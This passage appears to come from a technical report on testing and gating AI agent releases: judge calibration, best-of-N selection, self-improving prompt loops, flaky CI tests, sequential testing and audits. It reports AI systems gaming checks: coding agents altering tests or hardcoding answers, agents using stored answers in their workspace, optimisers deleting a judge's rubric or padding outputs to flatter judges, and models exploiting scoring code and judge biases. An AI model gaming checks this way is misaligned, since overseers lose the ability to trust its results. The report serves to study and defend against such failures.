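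All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by calibrating on replies from some chatbots and judging replies from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of splits. Larger changes can break the guarantee. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that a judge calibrated on one mix of cases may not be calibrated on another, and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites evidence that guarantees fail when the data change unless someone verifies them again.

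The guarantee is also an average over all accepted verdicts, so it can hold even if the judge is confidently wrong about one kind of conversation. This is a serious weakness when failures are rare. If one conversation in 100 is unsafe, a judge that confidently passes everything is wrong only 1% of the time, which easily meets a 10% target. A safety gate therefore needs a separate limit on how many unsafe conversations the judge confidently passes. To show with 90% confidence that the judge does this for fewer than 5% of them, the shop would need 45 labelled unsafe conversations, none of them confidently passed. At one unsafe conversation in 100, finding 45 would mean labelling about 4,500, so the shop would probably have to stage some.

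## Systems tuned to pass the check

The shop's team can estimate how often its judge wrongly passes an unsafe conversation by testing the judge on ordinary conversations. That estimate is no longer reliable once the team uses the verdicts to choose which version of the agent goes forward. A developer may retry a failed build, a program may rewrite the agent's instructions until the score rises, or training may reward the model for passing. All three favour versions that the check wrongly passes.

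### Taking the best of many attempts

Suppose the pass mark is 5, every version of the agent deserves a 4, and the judge adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Every version should fail. If the team tries several and submits the one with the highest score, this happens:

| Versions tried | Average highest score | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 16% |
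| 4 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 16 | 5.8 | 94% |

The judge is no noisier than before, but the team has selected the version whose score was inflated most by error. Scoring the winner again exposes random error, because the new score will be 4 on average, but it doesn't expose a bias such as a tendency to score one version's phrasing higher.

With a deterministic check, resubmitting the same version gives the same verdict, but submitting different versions can still produce a false pass. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeating a check on one answer, which can make the verdict more dependable, from drawing new answers until one passes, which is a search.

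Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for such a search. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt is both good and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. If the system submits a random one of the accepted attempts, then after N tries:

chance of submitting a good one = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose one version in 20 is safe, and the gate passes 90% of safe versions and 10% of unsafe ones. Then the chance that a version is safe and passes, *a*, is 0.045, and the chance that any version passes, *s*, is 0.14. With one attempt, the team releases an unsafe version 9.5% of the time. With up to 20 attempts, it releases a safe version 31% of the time and an unsafe one 65% of the time. Only 32% of releases are safe, however many attempts the team makes.

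Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made the basic argument about programs that a model rewrites until they pass unit tests. In their experiments, a program that passed after more attempts was less likely to be correct, because wrong programs were more likely to pass on the problems that needed many tries. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the harm from a hidden bug outweighed the benefit of a correct program.

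### Reusing the same test cases

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. They also scored the resulting instructions on 600 items that the loop never used.

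With 16 test items, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the unused items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the scores of the loops with 16 items rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The loop had selected instructions that happened to suit those 16 items. Fixed rules graded all the answers, so an erratic judge was not the cause. A team that tunes its agent against the same few saved conversations will have this problem even if its check is a perfect database rule.

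Stricter acceptance rules, such as requiring a statistically significant improvement, did no better than keeping anything that scored higher. Scoring the first and latest instructions on a separate audit set of 64 items, which the loop had never used for selection, removed the average exaggeration of the gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The audit set works only as long as nobody uses it for selection.

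### Judges as targets

A judge that agrees fairly well with people can still be poor at choosing between similar candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the reply it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random selection.

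Much of the 0.47 correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good replies in general. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two replies tied about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test on pairs, asking the judge to compare two replies directly raised the share of the gain it captured from 21% to 61%. The shop's team should therefore test its judge on versions of the same conversation if it plans to use the judge to choose between them.

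The errors that reach a check may also be unusually hard for it to detect. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors yet miss those its own generator tends to make, and cites evidence that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch.

Training a model against a judge puts more pressure on the judge than using it to pick from a handful of replies. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, as in the formula X = S + B + E. They planted a known bias by adding a bonus whenever a reply showed a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using certain words.

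In six of eight settings, the small model learned during training to exploit the judge's bonus for a favoured feature. The judge's total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a test of health advice, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with no bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The model tended to find a bias sooner when the favoured feature was already common in good answers. In the other two settings it never exploited the bias, perhaps because the feature was too rare for training to reinforce.

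The bonus was large, at half a point when any score above half a point counted as success, so a judge's natural biases may take longer to do damage. But training can amplify small quirks too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and that several later models became fixated on them.

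### The deleted rubric

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrite prompts automatically, mostly for contract and compliance review. One loop was instead meant to improve a judge that rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. An optimiser, itself a language model, rewrote the judge's instructions, and a program kept the version whose ratings were closest to the reference ratings.

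In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings, so the program that read its replies hit an error each time and silently entered a default score of 3 for every quality. These 3s were closer to the human average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92 and the selection program chose the empty prompt. A person found the problem in an audit.

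The fault was in deterministic code. The parser treated a missing verdict as an average one, and the selection program used only the mean error, which a constant score can improve. Checking that the scores varied would have caught the fault, as would the rule in *AgentTrustCI* that a malformed verdict goes to a person.

Wahi counts eleven failure modes, although the list has twelve entries, and sorts them into biased judges, faulty scoring code, wrong labels and gaming of the score. Several others did as much harm as the deleted rubric:

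- A program that imported human labels marked some faulty contracts as compliant. The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions, because following those rules counted as an error.
- Agents found stored answers in their workspace and scored 100% on a contract test. Without access to the files, the same agent scored 68.1%.
- An optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

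Four rounds of rewording the software judge's rubric did not increase exact agreement with the reference ratings. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement from an initial 46.3% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that constraints on a judge's output work better than advice about what to value. That may be right, but the gain was three more matches among 54 code collections, and a model had written the reference ratings for 39 of them.

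### Letting a mechanical rejection stand

Wahi's remedy is to demote the judge from final authority to adviser. Each proposed change to a prompt now goes through three stages:

1. Fixed checks limit the number of edits and examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the required output format is intact.
2. A judge reads the change and decides whether it states a general rule or merely memorises test cases.
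3. The system applies the change, reruns the tests and reverts it if the pass rate falls.

A change must pass both the fixed checks and the judge, so the judge can't overrule a mechanical rejection. The optimiser may learn to write changes that persuade the judge, but persuasive wording doesn't affect the result of a program that counts edits.

Over about 50 rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversions. Six of these, nearly half, were changes that the fixed checks and the judge had both approved but that lowered the pass rate when the tests were rerun, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. On the free-form contract tasks, a model judge also marks the tests, so even this final test stage is not fully deterministic.

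The 13 events are weak evidence of how much harm the design prevents. One of them is the deleted rubric, which Wahi says the program promoted and a person caught. Wahi also did not run the same loops without the checks as a comparison.

Wahi is candid about what remains unsolved:

- The judge in the second stage has the same weaknesses as any other, and it reads text written to win its approval.
- The optimiser gets up to three attempts and remembers the judge's objections, so a change accepted on the third try may only be better aimed at the judge.
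- Fixed checks catch what somebody thought to list. A forbidden instruction in unfamiliar words gets through.
- The written limits given to the optimiser were looser than the ones the program enforced, which caused two of the 13 rejections.
- No fixed check stops a judge from ranking a typing error above a serious breach, or from failing sound reasoning because it uses different words.
- Most held-out sets contain only four to eight cases, too few to show whether an improvement generalises.

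All the results also come from single runs with one family of models.

### Decoy edits in a local loop

Wang and Kong (2026), in *Local-First RSI*, compared the two kinds of gate. Their loop ran on a laptop, where one small model rewrote the prompt that another used to condense text. The deterministic gate counted how many required items and rules remained in the condensed text, and kept an edit to the prompt only if a statistical test found a real improvement. The other gate was a local model judge with 32 billion parameters that scored the text from 0 to 10.

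The researchers planted decoy edits designed to please a judge without improving the result, along with one genuine improvement. Over three runs, the gates kept:

| | Deterministic gate | Local judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Genuine improvement | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The 11 decoys came in only five styles, three of which appeared in every run. A bigger limitation is that Wang and Kong measured the "true" gain with the same kind of item count that the deterministic gate used, so the gate was bound to do well. No decoy targeted the count itself, for example by keeping every required item in condensed text that makes no sense. The experiment shows that flattering phrasing fooled this judge, but not that the item count is a good measure of condensed text.

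Wang and Kong concede that a judge is "a defensible selection signal" at cloud scale, where the models that propose edits are strong enough to find real improvements. On a laptop, they argue, the proposing model is about as weak as the judge, and flattery is the easiest way for it to raise its score. They did not test a stronger judge. They also accept that their gate only works where a program can score the output.

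### Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Coding agents provide the clearest evidence that a deterministic check can become a target. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the unit tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks based on real software projects, although its prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. It passed 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained problems.

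Small changes to the setup had large effects. On another version of the short problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating on the software projects, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting GPT-5 hand an impossible task to a person cut its cheating rate on a second set of software tasks from 54% to 9%.

These rates come from tasks with no honest way to pass, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on normal ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 solvable problems, and each agent wrote the expected answers into its program or altered the tests in at most about 2% of cases. On nine problems with faulty or overly narrow tests, each agent wrote in the expected answers two to four times, so bad tests seem to provoke much of this behaviour.

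More often, an agent passes the tests with a program that only partly works. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) let agents see tests of single features and then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) produced a table of stored answers instead. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but discarded it for a version that passed more of the visible tests.

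Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking". The term is too broad, because they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together. Both kinds of failure are still false passes when the visible tests are used as a gate. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

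A judge can sometimes catch cheating that the tests miss. In the EvilGenie experiments, the better judges made almost no mistakes in spotting cheating on the solvable problems, and hidden tests added little. However, there were only 12 cases to find. In ImpossibleBench, judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software projects, where they had much more code to read.

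Cheating can also make a measurement nearly meaningless. In June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, described models that exploited faults in METR's scoring code, even though they disavowed such strategies when asked. A year later, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

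## Gates on code changes and releases

Even if nobody tunes an agent to its checks, a gate can block sound changes because it combines many results that are each slightly unreliable. Suppose a developer at the shop shortens the agent's instructions to make its replies quicker. The change goes through these steps:

1. The CI server builds the agent with the new instructions.
2. The agent works through 200 test cases, with a second model playing the customer.
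3. The database rule checks each end state, and a judge reads each transcript to see whether the customer confirmed any return. A case passes only if it passes both checks.
4. The server compares the results with the gate's threshold, then merges or blocks the change.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose the change is sound, but each of the 200 cases has a 1% chance of failing because the judge misreads the transcript. If the gate requires every case to pass, the chance that the change gets through is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the gate blocks about 87% of sound changes.

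The team could run the judge three times on each saved transcript and take the majority verdict. If the runs err independently, the chance of a wrong failure falls to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03% per case:

| Cases in the gate | Sound changes blocked, one judge run | Sound changes blocked, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 87% | 6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 26% |

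The vote should cover the judge's runs, not the agent's. If it covered the agent's runs, an agent that skips the confirmation in one conversation out of ten would pass a majority vote of three runs 97% of the time.

The gate could instead require a pass rate of 95%, or 190 of the 200 cases. A sound change produces two wrong failures on average, so the gate would almost never block it. But the gate would also accept up to ten real failures. Suppose five of the 200 cases test whether the agent asks for the confirmation, and the shorter instructions cause it to stop asking. All five cases fail, but the change still passes about 99% of the time.

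The team can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for the five confirmation cases. If all five must pass, with three judge runs each, that requirement blocks only about 0.15% of sound changes. The other 195 cases can keep the 95% threshold.

### Flaky tests

Software engineers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code. Common causes include processes that run in an unpredictable order and outside services that sometimes fail. Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. An average project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so roughly 15 would fail even if the code was correct.

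At Google, 84% of test changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. A flaky test can also fail because of a real bug, so these failures were not necessarily all false alarms. Engineers needed to do more work to tell whether a failure came from a real bug or was a false alarm.

The 84% figure is still in circulation. Atlassian's *Introducing Flaky Test Detection in Bitbucket Tests* presents it as a 2026 benchmark, but TestDino's *Flaky Test Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which it cites, traces the number to Google's 2016 post. Newer measurements vary widely, partly because they count different things:

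- At GitHub, 9% of commits had at least one build that failed because of a flaky test, according to GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020). The company then introduced a system to manage such tests.
- At Atlassian in 2025, flaky tests caused 15% of failures in the code behind its Jira product and 21% of failed main builds of Jira's user interface, according to figures that TestDino collected.
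- In *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026), only 7 of 2,162 commits (0.32%) showed flaky behaviour. The researchers were measuring energy use and found the flaky tests by accident.

In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) found that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail at the same time, with 13.5 tests per cluster on average. The 87% figure assumes that tests fail independently, which this finding makes less plausible. If the shop's 200 cases formed 15 groups whose members always failed together, a 1% failure rate would block 14% of sound changes instead of 87%. Clustering also reduces repair work, because fixing one cause can fix a dozen tests.

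### How a noisy gate loses its authority

Micco reported that engineers at Google commonly ignored legitimate failures in flaky tests, and compared this to airline pilots ignoring an alarm with a history of false signals. GitLab's handbook page *Flaky tests* gives the same problem as its reason for managing such tests.

Ignoring such a gate can be reasonable. Suppose 5 of every 100 changes at the shop are faulty and the gate that allows no failures blocks all five. It also blocks 82 of the 95 sound changes, so an engineer who assumes that a block is a false alarm will be right 94% of the time. Once engineers override blocks out of habit, the faulty changes get through too. False blocks therefore take time to investigate and eventually lead to false passes.

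Google's remedies had drawbacks. Engineers could mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. For a 15-minute test, this meant waiting 45 minutes to learn about a real fault. Another tool quarantined the flakiest tests by removing them from the gate and filing a bug report. Micco warned that this could hide a real bug. In a safety gate, quarantining the only test of a policy clause leaves that clause unchecked.

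Some build failures are repeatable but unrelated to the change. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) distinguishes these from flaky failures. Rerunning the build won't clear them, but running the old version under the same conditions will show that it fails too.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Measuring a change in the agent's behaviour takes many runs, which can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that testing 50 cases 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per complex run. *AgentAssay* is a framework for testing agents after each change. One of its methods is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test stops once the evidence is strong enough, so the number of runs isn't fixed in advance.

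The team first chooses a good pass rate and a bad one, for example 90% and 80%. It also chooses the error rates it will tolerate, for example a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. A program then keeps a running total, starting from zero:

- Each pass adds ln(0.80 / 0.90), or −0.118.
- Each failure adds ln(0.20 / 0.10), or +0.693.

The agent passes if the total falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95), or −2.25, and fails if the total rises to ln(0.90 / 0.05), or +2.89. While the total is between these limits, the program runs the agent again. Twenty successful runs in a row are enough for the agent to pass, and five failed runs in a row are enough for it to fail.

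The test takes longer when results are mixed. The formulas in *AgentAssay* give an average of about 54 runs, whether the true pass rate is 90% or 80%. A conventional test with the same error rates needs about 100. Bhardwaj's worked example gives averages of 52 and 34 runs, which do not match the formulas.

The paper's headline saving of 78% comes from experiments in which the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. Every run in that comparison passed, so the test always stopped as early as it could, and the results don't show how well the method catches a fall in the pass rate. Bhardwaj also reports a 100% saving from analysing stored recordings, but acknowledges that detecting a regression in a new version requires new runs.

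Stricter safety requirements need more runs. Lowering the chance of passing a bad agent from 10% to 1% raises the minimum number of runs needed to pass from 20 to 39. If a good agent passes 99% of runs and a bad one passes 95%, with the original error rates, the minimum is 55 runs, all of them passes. The team has to set these rates before it sees any results.

*AgentAssay* also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", which sends the decision to a person. Suppose an agent needs a pass rate of at least 85%. If it passes 45 of 50 runs, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval starts at about 79%, so the result is inconclusive. At the same observed rate, the result is still inconclusive after 100 runs but becomes a pass after 200. Without the third verdict, a gate would have to treat weak evidence as either a pass or a failure.

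When a gate tests many cases separately, *AgentAssay* requires stronger evidence so that false alarms don't accumulate. With 200 cases and an overall 5% limit on false alarms, the strongest result must have less than a 0.025% (0.05 / 200) probability of arising by chance. This reduces the risk of blocking a sound change but makes a fault in a single case harder to detect.

### A gate tested with planted faults

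*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) tests a release gate on an assistant that sends support tickets to the right department. The gate combines measures such as task success, policy compliance, cost and speed into one score. Policy compliance has only 15% of the weight in one version of the score, so a fast assistant could score well despite many violations. To prevent this, the gate also sets a separate requirement for compliance.

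Maiorano planted two faults in the assistant's prompt and compared each faulty version with the latest baseline, using 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets. One fault removed key safety constraints, and the other changed how the assistant routed tickets:

| Tickets | Planted fault | Policy pass rate, before and after | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Safety constraints removed | 97% to 0% | Blocked |
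| IT | Safety constraints removed | 93% to 0% | Blocked |
| Customer support | Routing changed | 97% to 88% | Blocked |
| IT | Routing changed | 93% to 92% | Blocked |

The first two rows show only that the gate catches large failures, since almost any check would detect a fall to zero. The last row is less convincing because the drop amounts to one or two tickets, and task success fell by only about three percentage points. In other tests, the policy pass rate of an unchanged prompt varied by 2.5 points between samples of 200 IT tickets. A gate that blocks on such small differences would probably block many harmless changes. Maiorano did not report running the gate on an unchanged prompt, which would have measured how often it does so.

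An ordinary revision of the prompt may be a more realistic test. The second version replied faster, but its policy pass rate was about 8 points lower on both kinds of ticket, and lower in all six pairs of runs. A gate should catch this sort of change, because a developer trying to speed up the assistant might easily accept it.

### A gate with fixed thresholds

The second gate, which Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes, used fixed thresholds. It ran after every merge for four weeks on an assistant for marketing analysis, with a set of tests that grew from 59 to 133. To be promoted, a build had to meet five conditions:

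- at least 80% of tasks succeed
- at least 90% of research conversations keep their context
- 95% of replies arrive within 15 seconds
- at least 95% of safety tests pass
- at least 80% of answers that need a source cite one

The gate rolled back a build if any measure fell far below its threshold, and held it for human review if the shortfall was smaller. Of 38 runs, it promoted 36, held none and rolled back two. Both rollbacks came at the start, when only half of the answers that needed a source cited one.

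All but two of the promoted builds failed 2% to 4% of their safety tests. The safety pass rate was 97% in every run with 59 or 86 tests, so the same tests may have been failing each time. If so, the 95% threshold allowed builds with a known fault to be promoted.

Maiorano then checked the gate's verdicts on 60 individual replies, 40 that it had passed and 20 that it had failed. Two people and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed the replies without seeing the verdicts. The two people agreed on 83.3% of replies, with a kappa of 0.36. The judge and the gate agreed on only 63.3%, with a kappa of 0.13. The published agreement figures also imply how many replies each person rejected:

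| Reviewer | Rejected, of 40 the gate passed | Rejected, of 20 the gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 6 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 |
| Model judge | 9 | 7 |

The second person rejected 10% of the replies in each group, so the gate's verdict did not predict that person's judgment of quality. The main reason is that 16 of the gate's 20 failures were for slowness, which a reader of the text can't see. Maiorano reasonably concludes that the gate and the judge cover different faults and complement each other, but this also means that a pass from the gate is weak evidence about content. The judge rejected nine of the replies that the gate passed, including some that broke off early and some that invented product features.

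### Comparing each change with the last release

A fixed threshold tests whether a version is good enough, but a version can pass it and still be worse than the last one. The planted-fault gate compared versions by their overall pass rates. A paired comparison is usually more sensitive because it runs both versions on the same cases and identifies which results changed.

Suppose the shop's last release passes 180 of 200 cases and the new version passes 170:

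| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Last release passes | 166 | 14 |
| Last release fails | 4 | 16 |

If the team compares only the totals, two equally good versions would show a gap this large by chance about 6% or 7% of the time. The paired comparison uses only the 18 cases whose results changed and leaves out the 182 that stayed the same. If the versions were equally good, each of the 18 would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and 14 or more would get worse only 1.5% of the time. The paired comparison therefore gives considerably stronger evidence. It also gives developers a list of the 14 transcripts that got worse, which they can read.

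The threshold would have to be strict to notice the change at all. A gate that required 80% would pass both versions.

Pairing also cancels out a judge's general harshness, but only if the same judge scores both versions. A team that changes judges therefore has to rescore the old transcripts. If the provider has updated the model behind the agent, the team has to rerun the old version as well.

A paired comparison ignores the 16 cases that both versions fail, which could include a serious safety fault. It can also miss a slow decline. If the agent loses one point per release, no single drop may look significant, but after ten releases the agent is ten points worse. The shop should therefore keep a fixed minimum for each safety clause and occasionally compare the current version with a much older release.

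### What to run on each commit, each night and each release

Small tests are better suited to a gate that runs on every commit because they are less often flaky. Listfield (2017), in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, found that 0.5% of Google's small tests were flaky in a given week, compared with 1.6% of medium tests and 14% of large ones. A live test of the shop's agent involves two language models, a database and perhaps a judge, so it counts as a large test.

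Speed is a less serious obstacle. The marketing assistant's gate took a median of about seven minutes, and about 13 minutes with 133 tests. Running every test three times would take about 40 minutes, which is too long to wait after each small edit.

Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per case in CI and says this is enough to detect a drop of 15 percentage points. That seems optimistic, because with a 5% limit on false blocks, 30 runs would detect a fall from 90% to 75% only about 65% of the time. For releases, Bhardwaj suggests a larger, fixed number of runs.

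*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) advises teams to set acceptance criteria for the agent's behaviour over many runs rather than for a single output. It also recommends testing the whole workflow before deployment in a copy of the live environment, including the records the agent changes. It cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered security, speed and similar requirements, so a team that runs its existing tests more often may still check very little about safety.

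A reasonable schedule for the shop would be:

| When | What to run | What stops the change |
|---|---|---|
| Every commit | Unit tests, static analysis, rules on recorded tool calls, and about 20 live safety cases | Any rule failure, or a safety failure that most of three judge runs confirm |
| Every night | All 200 cases on both the new version and the last release | Significantly more cases getting worse than better, or a new safety failure that a person confirms |
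| Every release | Sequential tests of each safety clause, the whole workflow in a copy of the live shop, and cases that nobody has used for tuning | A clause below its fixed minimum, or an inconclusive result that a person has not accepted |

Recorded tool calls can test the code around the agent, but not how the agent behaves after a change to its instructions or model. Such changes should go through the nightly tests before they merge.

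The team should also run the nightly comparison with the last release as both the old and new versions. Any block would then be false, so a few weeks of these runs would show how often the gate stops a harmless change.

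## Audits and certification

An outside auditor may review the shop's release months after it passed the gate. By then, the team may have changed the agent, and the provider may have retired the judge model.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor may want to repeat a verdict, to see whether the check really returned it, or to contest it by showing that it was wrong. For any conversation that the gate passed, the shop should be able to hand over:

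| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The original log of messages and tool calls | See whether the evidence reached the check complete |
| The exact text the check received | Rerun the check on the same input |
| The rule's code, or the judge's full prompt and policy | Compare it with the policy the shop claims to follow |
| Model version, temperature, seed and software versions | Recreate the conditions, or see which have changed |
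| The raw output and the program that read it | Find unreadable replies that the program counted as passes |
| Error rates on safe and unsafe cases, with the labelled cases | Estimate how often such a verdict is wrong |

Most of this is ordinary record-keeping. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* tells evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, and Weng and colleagues' Judge Card would hold much of the rest. Teams are more likely to lack the records in the first and last rows of the table. Those records matter most for contesting a verdict, because the others only help an auditor reproduce it.

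Error rates also depend on where the gold labels came from. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented product recommendations, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge pulls the labels towards the judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that a predictor using only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections, so a judge could match many of them without understanding the text. It recommends stating how the researchers obtained each label. Researchers can do this in a sentence at the time, but nobody can reconstruct the information later.

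### Evidence lost before it reaches the judge

*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline whose records looked sound although the judges had received almost nothing to assess. The pipeline converted recorded runs of tool-using agents into text so that a judge could decide whether a particular step was a mistake. The conversion program copied messages and tool results but left out the tool calls. Agents often call a tool without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps under assessment appeared blank.

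Every file still matched its hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents and that changes if the contents change. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the program computed the hash, but here the calls were already missing by then.

The judges' answers did not expose the fault either. Five judges read each step twice, and the researchers counted a flag only if both readings called the step an error. On the blank steps, with nothing after them to give context, the results were:

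| Judge | Flagged, of 26 blank steps that were errors | Flagged, of 27 blank steps that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 19 | 17 |

Opus 5 abstained at least once on every blank step, which was sensible, but the analysis counted this as finding no error. The other judges often marked blank steps as errors, whether or not the agent had acted correctly. With the calls restored, Opus 5 flagged 20 of the 30 error steps in these shortened records, up from 2.

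The omission also created a false research finding. The study was meant to measure whether seeing the rest of a run helps a judge recognise an earlier mistake. For Opus 5, seeing the rest of the run seemed to add 13 more flags on error steps than on correct ones. Restoring the omitted calls cut that difference to 2.

Two separately written programs had checked the files and passed them. When Xia and colleagues inserted a tool result with no matching call, both programs missed it because they checked for calls without results but not for results without calls. One program also compared a text's hash with a second hash of the same text, so that check could never fail. The two programmers had worked from the same written plan, and their programs shared a blind spot, much as model judges from different companies do.

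Xia and colleagues propose four requirements, each with a test:

1. Everything the judge needs survives the conversion to text. Convert a step that consists only of a tool call, and look for the call.
2. The checking programs cover every requirement. Break each requirement on purpose and see whether they notice.
3. A failed check stops the process. Make one fail, then try to continue.
4. The judge reads exactly the file that passed. Change the file after the check and see whether the judge still receives it.

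These tests can run without a live judge, because a small program can take the judge's place and record the input it receives. After the researchers added three controls, the pipeline stopped 18 of 19 planted faults, and the remaining one was harmless. The researchers knew the code when they wrote the faults, and they chose this pipeline because they had already found the omission. The study therefore shows how such a fault can go undetected, but it doesn't measure how common such faults are.

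The same fault at the shop would produce false passes. If the exported transcript omitted the tool call that records a return, the judge would pass it because it would show no return to confirm. The database rule would be unaffected because it reads the orders directly. An auditor should compare a few of the judge's inputs with the original logs before reading any verdicts.

A capable judge can't be relied on to fill such gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) compared judges with a plain lookup at spotting clauses that were no longer in force, giving both the same deliberately damaged record. In one comparison, with half the record's links missing, the judge caught 25 faults that the lookup missed, and the lookup caught 24 that the judge missed.

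### Whether written reasons are evidence

Suppose a model judge passes a return and writes that the customer confirmed it in the seventh message. The auditor can check that statement by reading the message, but has to delete the message and run the judge again to find out whether it decided the verdict. If the judge still passes the conversation, the verdict did not depend on the stated reason.

This second test matters because a judge's explanation can leave out what influenced it. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred a reply with an added apology to an otherwise identical one, but a judge is unlikely to give the apology as its reason. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden shortcuts of this kind.

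A judge's written reasons are more useful for finding faults in its instructions. *Not all judges are equal*, which reports a hand review of thirty cases, describes a judge that correctly noted that a reply discussed the wrong subject and failed to answer the question. The judge still passed the reply, because its instructions were to look for false claims about the right subject and the reply contained none. Only the written reasons showed that the instructions were too narrow.

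An auditor should treat a model judge's stated reasons for a verdict as leads to check. A deterministic rule's code is better evidence of how a verdict was reached, because the code produced it.

### Google's method for auditing judges

In October 2026, Google outlined a way to audit judges. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports it, the method has three parts:

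- Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary.
- Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using statistics that correct for chance agreement.
- Use more than one judge, with separate judges for separate criteria and at least two models scoring each output.

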